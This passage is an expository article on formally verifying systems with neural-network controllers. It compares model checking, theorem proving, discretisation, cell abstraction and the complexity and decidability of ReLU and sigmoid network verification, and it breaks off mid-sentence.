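# Model checking and theorem proving for systems with real-valued neural networks

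## What do model checkers and theorem provers each do with a neural controller?

Formal verification uses mathematics, rather than trials, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to processor circuits, communication protocols and operating-system kernels. Physical systems controlled by trained neural networks, such as drones, car cruise control and medical devices, are a newer and more difficult target. Model checking automatically searches through everything a system can do, and either establishes that the requirement holds or produces a concrete run that breaks it. In theorem proving, people, software or both construct a logical proof in a program that checks each step. These two families of methods developed separately, but much of the recent work on neural controllers combines them.

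### The network and the machine around it

For the purposes of proof, a trained network is a function from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. If it takes m numbers and returns n, mathematicians write f : ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. In a feed-forward network the numbers pass through a series of layers and never loop back. Each layer takes the vector x that the previous layer produced and computes

max(0, Wx + b)

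entry by entry, where the matrix W holds the layer's weights and the vector b its biases. The function max(0, ·) goes by the name of ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and a network that uses it is a ReLU network. (The last layer often leaves the ReLU out, so that outputs can be negative.) Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification normally starts afterwards, when they are constants.

A ReLU neuron has two phases, returning 0 in one and its input unchanged in the other (Attala, 2023, *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*). Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, which greatly helps in proving its properties. The difficulty is the number of pieces, since a hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of phases.

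A neural network acts as a controller when its outputs drive another system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, a benchmark from a yearly competition for verification tools. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the speed of a car that follows another car. It reads five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed) and returns an acceleration command. The two cars are the plant, the physical process under control. The plant's state consists of six numbers, the position, speed and acceleration of each car, and differential equations determine how it changes under a given command. Every 0.1 seconds the controller takes new readings and issues a new command. Each command changes the plant's state and so affects the next readings, which makes the controller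 and plant a closed loop.

The requirement in this benchmark is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, the gap must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the speed of the car behind. The starting positions and speeds are ranges, so the claim covers infinitely many runs, but it is a bounded-time claim because it covers only the first five seconds of each. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use an older example with an unbounded-time claim. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind, and it must never leave the road, however long the run, if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. Verifying a finite number of seconds does not prove this claim without a further argument.

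### Searching for a bad run

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and J. P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed model checking in the early 1980s. As Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe it in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), the user supplies a model and a property. The model is a set of states, the possible steps from each state to the next, and labels for the basic facts that hold in each state. The property is a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually", so G ¬crash means "at every moment, no crash". The tool explores the model and returns either "holds" or a counterexample, a run that shows how the property fails. Some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples, because most programs have mistakes and a counterexample shows an engineer where one is.

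The simplest way to explore a system is to visit its states one at a time, as an explicit-state model checker does. It keeps a list of the states it has visited, takes every possible step from each of them, and stops when no step leads to a new state. This method requires finitely many states, and in practice not too many. Clarke and colleagues give a million as a size it can manage.

A symbolic model checker works on whole sets of states. The formula 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 describes infinitely many values of x in a few symbols, and the checker can compute where a step takes all of them in one operation. It starts from the initial states, adds the states the system can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, and checks whether the growing set contains any bad states. For digital circuits, whose states are strings of zeros and ones, representing sets symbolically raised the number of states that could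 be checked to 10²⁰ and later past 10¹²⁰. For plants with real-valued states, the sets are intervals, polyhedra or more elaborate shapes, and all four tools in the 2026 competition compute with such sets.

The exact set of reachable states often has a shape too complex to work with, so many tools replace it with a simpler, larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the over-approximation contains no bad states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain bad states, the apparent violation may be real, or it may be spurious because the tool added those states and the system never reaches them.

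### Building a proof

A theorem prover's user writes definitions and a statement in a formal logic and then has to derive the statement. Isabelle/HOL, one of the leading provers, uses higher-order logic, which *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes as a typed predicate calculus that includes functions, truth values and sets. The user can write "for every real number x" or "for every function f" in this logic and reason about all the cases together.

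Such a proof can be trusted because of a design that Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s for a prover called Edinburgh LCF. Milner made "theorem" a protected type of data. Only one part of the program, the kernel, can create a value of that type, and only by applying the inference rules of the logic. Users mostly work backwards from the goal. They apply a tactic, a small program that replaces the goal with subgoals that should together suffice, and continue until the remaining subgoals are trivial. The kernel must then derive the theorem forwards from the pieces, so a faulty tactic cannot produce a false theorem. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains that bugs outside the kernel lead only to an error message, when the kernel rejects the proof.

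A theorem prover can treat a neural network like any other mathematical object. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) defines feed-forward networks in Isabelle/HOL and includes an importer for networks from TensorFlow.js, a common machine-learning library. Isabelle/UTP, another library for the same prover, lets users model programs and communicating processes, so they can also reason about the software around the network.

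Theorem proving has traditionally required a lot of human labour. In the 2009 lecture, Emerson recalled that proofs about large programs had been "just too hard to construct" by hand, which was the motive for model checking. That objection is now much weaker. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with Isabelle's own automation and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark from the operating-system kernel seL4. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an AI agent that edits Isabelle files, looks up known facts and inspects the open goals much as a human user would. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) had an agent prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core modules of Iris, a logic for concurrent programs, in the prover Rocq (formerly Coq) with no human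 help. None of these experiments involved a neural controller, and somebody still had to decide what each theorem should state.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The network N(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) has one input, one neuron and one output. For real x from 0 to 1, the output is 0 up to x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The claim that the output is at most 1 is therefore true, and the claim that it is at most 0.9 is false.

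A tester runs the network on chosen inputs, say 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The largest output is N(0.95) = 0.9, so both claims pass all ten tests, even though every x above 0.95 violates the false one. Random inputs can miss these violations too. The violating inputs make up a twentieth of the range, so twenty random tests miss them all with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%.

An explicit-state model checker does the same arithmetic for every state of a finite model, so someone must first replace the interval with a finite list of values (discretisation). With the list 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the checker tries all eleven values, confirms "at most 1" and refutes "at most 0.9" with the counterexample x = 1, whose output is 1. If the list is instead the tester's ten inputs, which don't include x = 1, the checker returns "holds" for both claims. Both do hold in the ten-state model, but "at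 most 0.9" is false for the network.

Symbolic methods take the interval whole. If x lies in [0, 1], then 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU turns that into [0, 1]. This settles the true claim for every real x. A neural solver, a tool such as Marabou that automatically decides or bounds properties of one pass through a network, can get there by looking for a violation. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form of the question:

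for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The solver searches for an x that satisfies the precondition P and violates the postcondition Q. For "at most 0.9", that means an x between 0 and 1 with N(x) > 0.9. In the neuron's inactive phase the output is 0, which doesn't violate the bound. In the active phase the condition becomes 2x − 1 > 0.9, or x > 0.95, so x = 1 is a counterexample. For "at most 1", a violation in the active phase would require x > 1, which is out of range, so neither phase has a counterexample and the property is proved.

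In a theorem prover the true claim takes two lines:

From x ≤ 1 it follows that 2x − 1 ≤ 1.
Since 0 ≤ 1 as well, max(0, 2x − 1) ≤ 1.

An Isabelle user would unfold the definition of N, use a tactic to split the maximum into the subgoals 0 ≤ 1 and 2x − 1 ≤ 1, and leave both to the prover's linear arithmetic. On the false claim, the subgoal 2x − 1 ≤ 0.9 stays open. This doesn't show that the claim is false, because tactics can also fail on true goals. But Isabelle also has tools that search for counterexamples, and the user can prove the negation, that some x between 0 and 1 gives an output above 0.9, with x = 1 as the witness.

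The prover also admits a more general theorem. For all real a and b, and every x from 0 to 1,

ReLU(ax + b) ≤ max(0, b, a + b),

because a straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends. This covers every network with one input and one ReLU neuron, infinitely many of them, and N is the case a = 2, b = −1.

### Soundness, completeness, automation, expressiveness

A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". Interval arithmetic and kernel-checked proof are sound for N. Testing is not, and explicit search is sound only for its finite list. Ordinary simulation of a plant can miss a real violation or report a false one, because the computer only approximates the solution of the differential equations. CORA, one of the competition tools, first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it repeats that run with set-based analysis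 because, as Sasaki and colleagues put it, "simulations are not sound".

A verification method is complete if it can settle every question within its scope, with a proof if the property is true and a counterexample if it is false. Attala divides network verifiers into complete and incomplete ones. Complete verifiers reason about the exact network and take exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers compute bounds on a simplified version, and these bounds may be too loose to settle the question. For example, N(x) − N(x) equals 0 for every x, but if N(x) is only known to lie in [0, 1], interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] because it ignores that both terms share the same x. It therefore cannot confirm that the difference stays below 0.5.

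Automation is how much of the work the tool does once the model and the property are in place. Clarke and colleagues call model checking a "push-button" method and say this is one reason for its success in industry. Expressiveness is the range of claims a user can state. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it may matter even more than efficiency, since a fast method is useless if it cannot express the requirement. Neural solvers have limited expressiveness. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that their standard query language can refer to only one network at a time, and the conditions on inputs and outputs are mostly linear. Higher-order logic can express both the theorem about all a and b and claims about unlimited time, but the prover may need a good deal of help to prove either.

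### One network, three questions

Suppose N now controls a water tank. Let x be the level, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and let N(x) set how far a drain opens. In each time step, the inflow raises the level by 0.1 and the drain lowers it by 0.2 × N(x). An engineer might want to know whether one pass through the network can return more than 1, whether the control program that contains the network sends the right commands, or whether the tank can overflow. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one may help very little in answering the others.

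A network that always returns 0 also satisfies "at most 1", but if it replaces N, an empty tank overflows at the eleventh step. N itself can return more than 1 if the sensor reports the level in centimetres, from 0 to 200, and the programmer forgets to divide by 200. At 150 centimetres, N then receives 150 and returns 299. The theorem about N is still true, because it covers only inputs between 0 and 1.

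With correct software, the tank is safe. If the level x is at most 0.5, the next level is x + 0.1; otherwise it is 0.6x + 0.3. A tank that starts at any level between 0 and 1 therefore stays between 0.1 and 0.9 from the next step on. Proving that the tank cannot overflow requires showing that the drain opens far enough when the tank is nearly full, which means N(x) ≥ 5x − 4.5. The proof does not use the bound N(x) ≤ 1.

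Daggitt and colleagues write a whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the software that contains it, and W is a model of the physical world around them. Much of the literature deals with only one of these levels. VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural solvers, covers N alone, while the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on covers the closed loop. Cordeiro and colleagues add a separate step between network and program that converts real quantities into the network's numbers and back. The forgotten division by 200 is an error in this step.

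The software level has had less attention. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock observed that existing formal work treated components other than the neural network informally or left them out. They set out to prove "module-level properties", which cover the entire control software. In *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended this work to a Segway robot, replacing one of its conventional controllers with a small network. They used Isabelle and Marabou to verify that the network's output stays within 0.085 of the original controller's, on a scale from 0 to 1. This proof compares two pieces of software and does not cover the Segway's motion. Showing that the Segway stays upright would require verifying the closed loop.

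### Two senses of "model checking"

Some researchers write that model checking does not work for neural networks, while others publish model-checking results about them. Much of the disagreement is over what "model checking" means. Attala holds that model-checking approaches are "not directly applicable" because networks operate on real numbers, and Attala and colleagues set aside FDR, a model checker for communicating processes, for the same reason. Both use the term to mean explicit search through finitely many states. Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP*, are more exact. They attribute the limitation only to explicit-state model checking and call for symbolic techniques instead, including theorem proving.

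The founders of model checking use the term more broadly. Clarke's abstract for a NASA symposium, *Model Checking*, defines the method for systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions, which includes any infinite system that someone can simplify to a finite one without losing the property being checked. Clarke and Lerda's survey, also titled *Model Checking*, describes the method's extension to systems with unbounded state spaces. In this broader sense, CORA and JuliaReach, two of the competition tools, are symbolic model checkers, and they routinely handle real-valued neural controllers, though mostly over bounded time. The claim that model checking cannot handle such controllers therefore applies to FDR but not to these tools.

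## Why can a model checker not simply enumerate the states?

An explicit-state model checker needs a finite number of states. Much robot software meets this requirement easily, since a mode switch or an "obstacle ahead" message takes only a few values. A neural controller's readings and commands are real-valued, so someone must first replace them with a finite set of values, and the result depends heavily on how they do this.

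### What FDR needs

FDR is an explicit-state checker for CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. A CSP process performs events, each usually made up of a channel name and a value. If a tank's sensor sends whole numbers from 0 to 10 on a channel called level, the possible events are level.0 to level.10. A controller waiting for a reading can accept any of these, so FDR gives that state eleven outgoing transitions. FDR compares two models, a specification and an implementation. It reports a refinement if the specification allows everything the implementation can do, and otherwise returns a sequence of events that breaks the specification.

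If the sensor returned any real number from 0 to 10, the waiting state would need uncountably many transitions, more than even an infinite list could contain. FDR's input language, CSPM, has no type for such a channel. The basic types in the University of Oxford's *Type System*, a page of the FDR manual, include truth values, characters and integers from −2³¹ + 1 to 2³¹ − 1, but not real or floating-point numbers. Elsewhere in the manual, the University of Oxford explains that a CSPM declaration must give the set of allowed values, whereas other languages require only a type. FDR does accept channels of infinite type, according to O'Reilly's *CSP from Casper*, a chapter on checking security protocols, as long as every input offers a finite choice and processes synchronise on finite sets of events. A controller that accepts any real reading does not meet these conditions.

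The finite sets also have to be small. Foster and colleagues write that explicit-state checking in practice means reducing each data type to "a small number of elements". The model in *Simple Actuator System (SAS) in CSPM* limits positions to whole numbers from −50 to 50 and voltages to whole numbers from −500 to 500, but one of its processes still has 13,812 states and 582,543 transitions.

### Counting floating-point numbers

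Computers store floating-point numbers rather than real numbers, and a 32-bit floating-point number has 2³² possible bit patterns, about 4.3 billion. A deployed network therefore has a finite set of possible inputs. For a network with one such input, a simple program could try every value in a few seconds or minutes.

Two inputs already give 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine that tried a billion of them per second would need 585 years. Restricting both inputs to the range from 0 to 1 would still leave 36 years of work, because floating-point numbers are denser near zero and about a quarter of all bit patterns fall in that range. The car-following controller from the verification competition has five inputs and so more than 10⁴⁸ combinations. These figures are for one pass through the network. In a closed loop, the state also includes every number that describes the plant.

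Cocotec, which distributes FDR, advertises checks of processes with billions of states. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) cites 10¹² states after compression, equivalent to roughly 10²⁰ without it, for the version that runs on a computer cluster. Compression would not spare the tool from enumerating the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs of a two-input network, even though 2⁶⁴ is less than 10²⁰. It merges states that behave the same from then on, and the tool would first have to run the network on every input to find out which ones lead to the same command.

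### Neurons that take turns

The number of states also grows if the model treats every neuron as a separate process running in parallel with the others, as the CSP model from the University of York does. Parallel processes can take their steps in any order, and each order is called an interleaving. If a layer has 20 neurons and each sends one result, the results can arrive in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, orders. An explicit-state checker recognises states it has already visited, so it doesn't follow each order separately. It still has to visit a state for every combination of neurons that have sent their results, which makes 2²⁰ states, about a million, for a single input to a single layer.

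Unlike the growth in values, the growth caused by the many possible orders of events can be avoided. Attala and colleagues allowed all the orders in their model because real implementations compute neurons in parallel to save time. They then proved that the order does not affect the output. The model is deterministic, even when the messages between neurons are hidden, and feeding the inputs in a fixed order does not change the outputs. They could therefore use a simpler model with only one order in their later proofs. FDR's partial-order reduction has a similar purpose and automatically skips redundant interleavings, although the University of Oxford still describes it as experimental. Neither method reduces the number of values that a channel can carry.

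### The Segway in FDR

The York group did run FDR on a neural controller, under conditions that made the numbers trivial. Their example was again the Segway, a two-wheeled robot that falls over unless its motors constantly correct its balance. One component of its control software, AnglePID, receives the current error in the robot's angle and a second number for the change in that error. It returns

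P × error + D × change,

where P and D are constants. Attala and colleagues replaced this component with a ReLU network that has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron.

They then discretised the network "to make model checking feasible". The illustration in Attala's thesis sets all the weights to 1 and all the biases to 0. If the error is 1 and the change is 0, the hidden neuron adds them and passes on 1, and the output neuron returns 1. The only externally visible events in this run are the two inputs and the output. FDR automatically showed that the network's process and the process the group's software had generated from the original AnglePID refined each other. Each allowed everything the other could do, so the two behaved identically.

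The network and the AnglePID formula agree exactly only because the numbers are so simple. With weights of 1 and biases of 0, the network returns the sum of its inputs whenever that sum is not negative, and the formula gives the same result if P and D are both 1. A trained network has fractional weights and only approximates the controller it replaces. Even if FDR could handle those weights, an exact refinement check would fail if the two outputs differed even slightly.

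Attala and colleagues describe the check as "a primary validation of our semantics". They had devised a way to translate any ReLU network into communicating processes, and needed evidence that the translation was right. A network process should accept its inputs, send its output and become ready for the next round, just as AnglePID does. If the translation had left a neuron waiting for a message that never arrived, the refinement would have failed. The check supports the translation, at least for this small network, but does not show whether the trained network balances the robot.

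To test the translation with realistic numbers, Attala ran programs instead of a model checker. He wrote the network in Java with double-precision arithmetic, following the structure of the CSP model, and compared it with versions in C++ and Python on 30,000 evenly spaced inputs. The outputs differed by at most 10⁻⁶, which he had expected because the C++ version used single precision. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the three programs compute the same function.

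FDR did better on another problem in the same project. A neuron's result has to reach every neuron in the next layer, but in the Java library an event can join only two processes. Attala replaced each shared event with a series of two-way events, and FDR proved the two arrangements equivalent for three senders and three receivers. This problem depends on which processes communicate and in what order, not on the numbers they send, so a small finite model leaves out nothing important.

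By 2025 the York group had a tool that automatically translated diagrams of robot software, including their neural components, into FDR's language. But they decided against using FDR for verification. Attala and colleagues wrote that it would require "a severe abstraction for scalability", in addition to the problem with real numbers. Attala's thesis describes model checkers as "not directly applicable", along with SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false settings that satisfy a logical formula. Attala adds that model checking robot software is challenging even without a neural network.

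The word "directly" matters because a finite model can still be useful for a real-valued network if someone can prove how far the network can deviate from it, or can build the model to include everything the network might do. The thesis also notes that a discretised or binary network is a discrete function, which a finite method can handle.

### What happens between the grid points

The simplest finite model of a network is a grid of input values. The function

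f(x) = ReLU(1 − 20|x − 0.05|)

shows how badly a grid can fail. A small ReLU network can compute it exactly, because |t| equals ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Two neurons in the first layer compute ReLU(x − 0.05) and ReLU(0.05 − x), and a neuron in the second layer multiplies both by −20, adds 1 and applies ReLU again.

Now let the grid be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function returns ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 at x = 0, and it also returns 0 at x = 0.1 and everywhere above that. A checker that tries all eleven values gets 0 every time and concludes that the output never exceeds 0.5. But the output is 1 at x = 0.05 and above 0.5 for every x between 0.025 and 0.075. If 1 means "full throttle", a controller that passes this check would still open the throttle fully at a reading the grid doesn't contain.

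A grid with half the spacing would include x = 0.05 and detect this spike, but it would miss a spike twice as steep that fits between two of its points. For every grid, some ReLU network returns 0 at all the grid points and 1 somewhere in between. The checker therefore needs some information about how fast this particular network's output can change.

A Lipschitz constant provides it. This is a number L such that

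|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

for all inputs x and y. With one input and a grid step of h, every x lies within h/2 of a grid point, so f(x) differs from the value at that point by at most Lh/2. The spike has L = 20. With h = 0.1 the possible error is 20 × 0.1 / 2 = 1, which is exactly the height of the spike that the grid missed. To bring the error down to 0.01, the step must be 0.001. A checker that finds no output above 0.49 on this finer grid has then proved that no output anywhere exceeds 0.5.

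The repair is sound, but it needs a very large number of points. A step of 0.001 means about 1,000 points for an input that ranges from 0 to 1, so five such inputs need 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ points. This count assumes that L is defined using the largest change in any single input as the distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the middle of a five-dimensional grid cell is √5 times further from the nearest corner, so the grid needs about 56 times as many points.

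Dedicated hardware that evaluated a billion points per second would take twelve days to get through 10¹⁵ points. With a sixth input, it would take 32 years. Another difficulty is that someone has to establish the constant for the trained network. A safe estimate multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between its inputs. If each of five layers can at most triple a difference, the estimate is 3⁵ = 243, even if the network as a whole never changes nearly that fast. Attala lists tools for finding tighter values, such as Fast-Lip and RecurJac.

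### Cells instead of points

In a closed loop, a grid can give wrong results even when the network itself causes no problems. Take the water tank again, whose level x becomes x + 0.1 − 0.2 × N(x) after each step. Suppose the model has only the levels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and rounds each new level to the nearest of these. If the drain never opens, an empty tank rises to 0.1 after one step, which the model rounds back to 0. The tank in the model therefore stays empty for ever, whereas the real tank would overflow.

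Finite abstraction avoids this mistake by dividing the range into cells that together contain every real value. The model has a transition from one cell to another whenever some point in the first might move into the second. If the exact set of successors is hard to compute, the modeller may add extra transitions but must not omit any. The resulting finite graph over-approximates the real system, and an explicit-state checker can search it.

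Suppose the tank's levels are divided into two cells, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. In the upper cell, N(x) can be anything from 0 to 1, so the drain lowers the level by between 0 and 0.2. The checker combines the highest level with the weakest drain, gets 1 + 0.1 − 0 = 1.1, and reports an overflow. This is a false alarm, because N returns 1 when the tank is full. It occurs because the cell does not record which drain value goes with which level.

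With four cells of width 0.25, the alarm disappears. In the top cell, N(x) is at least 0.5, so the drain removes at least 0.1 and the next level is at most 1. The other three cells lead to levels of at most 0.85, 0.6 and 0.35. No transition takes the level above 1, so the tank never overflows from any real starting level in it, however long it runs. This proof covers infinitely many states. Checking grid points, however many, could not prove the same claim without a bound on the behaviour between them.

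### Two controllers in cells

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applied this method to trained networks. For each cell and each possible action, a neural solver determined whether any point in the cell leads to that action. The method then assumed that every point in the cell could lead to every action the solver had found, which is the same over-approximation that caused the tank's false alarm. Finally, it computed a region containing every state the system could reach from the cell in one time step, and added a transition to every cell that overlaps this region. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) makes the same assumption about actions, and identifies cells with several possible actions as a source of error.

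Julian and Kochenderfer's first example was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one of them. The state is the car's position and velocity, and a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons controls whether the car pushes left, pushes right or coasts. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting state. A coarse division into cells makes this impossible, because where the car moves slowly, some points of a large cell are still in that cell one step later, so the graph contains a run in which the car stays there forever. They split such cells until none led back to itself, and ended up with 341,523 cells.

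ReluVal, a solver that works with intervals, found the possible actions for all the cells in 73 seconds on one processor. Reluplex, an older solver that splits on the phases of the neurons, took 57,360 seconds, or about 16 hours. Because of its numerical tolerance, it also reported three actions that occur just outside the cells concerned but not inside them. Julian and Kochenderfer also tried 100 random points in each cell, which took 173 seconds and missed one action in one cell. A missing action can leave a transition out of the graph, which then no longer covers everything the car can do. Once the actions were known, searching the graph took a couple of seconds and proved that the car always reaches the top.

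Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the engine's push, which is normally −1, 0 or 1. Their method could guarantee that the car would reach the top for disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations with the disturbance always working against the car, the car still reached the top for every value below 0.5. They attribute at least part of this gap to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

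They also verified an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Its state consists of the relative altitude, the climb rate, the seconds left until the aircraft meet horizontally and the previous advice. The last two are discrete, with 41 and 9 possible values, so only altitude and climb rate had to be divided into cells. This still makes 3.65 million cells. Checking nine possible pieces of advice in each cell took 32.8 million Reluplex queries and 175 hours of processor time. The checks proved that the aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically when they meet horizontally, provided that the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's acceleration stays within the assumed limits.

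When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed pilots to react up to three seconds late, the proof failed, this time because the system was unsafe. It advises an aircraft slightly below the other to descend, but its pilot is still climbing and ends up above. The system then changes its advice to "climb" just as the pilot begins to follow the earlier advice. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. A rule against reversing the advice more than once removed the problem, and the search confirmed that the modified system was safe.

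Smaller time steps make false alarms more common, although a controller that reacts more often usually performs better. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, with a second network standing in for the camera. The paper divides the aircraft's sideways position and heading into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. When the controller acted once per second, the method verified that the aircraft stays on the runway from 90% of the cells. This fell to 76% at ten times per second and to zero at a hundred. At a hundred times per second, the aircraft travels only 5 centimetres between commands, while each cell is more than 15 centimetres wide. Every step rounds the aircraft's possible positions outwards to whole cells, and a hundred roundings per second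 spread them over the edge of the runway.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error, which let them analyse a controller that acts continuously. This raised the verifiable share to 84%, or 83% with wider margins. But the guarantee depends on the network staying within the margin in every cell, and the neural solvers could not determine whether it does for about 80% of the cells, even though one solver was allowed up to twelve hours per query. The margins for those cells are based on sampled values rather than proof.

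These examples each have only two quantities that need dividing into cells. The car-following benchmark has six, and dividing each into 128 intervals would make 128⁶, or about 4.4 × 10¹², cells. ReluVal processed about 4,700 cells per second on the mountain car. At that rate, one processor would need about 30 years to process them all.

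## Which of these questions can any algorithm decide?

A better method might verify the car-following benchmark in far less than 30 years. But for some questions about neural controllers, no method can succeed every time, however much computing power it has. A yes/no question is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the correct answer for every input. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no". An undecidable question may still be semi-decidable.

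### One pass through a ReLU network

One question is whether a ReLU network with rational weights has an input that satisfies one list of linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies another. If the output conditions describe a violation, this is the query given to the neural solver.

An algorithm can always answer this question by splitting it into cases, one for each way of setting every neuron to active or inactive. For an active neuron with weighted sum z and output y, the algorithm adds the conditions z ≥ 0 and y = z. For an inactive neuron, it adds z ≤ 0 and y = 0. All the conditions in a case are then linear, so linear programming can determine whether they have a common solution. For each case, this takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

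For example, the network g(x) = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) returns the distance of x from ½. To decide whether it can return 0.6 for some x between 0 and 1, an algorithm can solve one linear program for each of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. If only the first neuron is active, x would have to be 1.1, and if only the second is active, x would have to be −0.1. Both values are out of range. If both neurons are active or both are inactive, x must be ½ and the output is 0. The network therefore cannot return 0.6 for any x between 0 and 1.

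In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, stated that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, so the result stands.

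Proving NP-completeness requires showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, since a computer can run the network on it and check the output. But an input consists of real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a short valid input always exists when there is a valid one. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of phases, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving a single linear program. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution made up of reasonably short fractions, so their proof also establishes what Katz and colleagues had not shown about inputs.

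The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, and both proofs do this by translating a problem called 3SAT into networks. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and the clause "x or y or z" becomes

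1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the clauses, so for m clauses its output is m exactly when all of them are true.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a real input can also be ½. The clauses "X or X or X" and "not X or not X or not X" contradict each other, but at x = ½ both equal 1 and the network returns the full score of 2. Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that every input from 0 to 1 passes this test, not only those close to 0 or 1, as Katz and colleagues had believed. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes g(x) − ½, with g as above, and requires the result to be exactly 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had also corrected this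 half in a longer version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). A fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons also limits the number of cases, so the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time. Until recently, people usually expected this because of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published proofs refuting it, though whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is still open. The one-layer version of Sälzer and Lange's translation turns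 a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m hidden neurons, so the hypothesis would have implied that verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. That argument no longer holds, but users of neural solvers will not notice a difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

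### Sigmoid and tanh

Some controllers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as tanh or the sigmoid

σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1).

These functions have no linear pieces, so there are no phases to split on. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the logical words "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Whether this remains true if the statements can also use the exponential function is a question that dates from the 1950s and appears to be still open in December 2026.

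*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) linked Tarski's problem to neural networks. One direction of the link is easy to show. A sigmoid neuron with input x and output y satisfies (eˣ + 1) × y = eˣ, and a similar equation holds for tanh. Every question about such a network is therefore a question about real arithmetic with exponentials, which an algorithm for Tarski's problem would answer.

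The opposite direction requires expressing arithmetic through neurons. A network can multiply a value by a fixed weight but cannot directly multiply two of its values together. Isac and colleagues therefore started with the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

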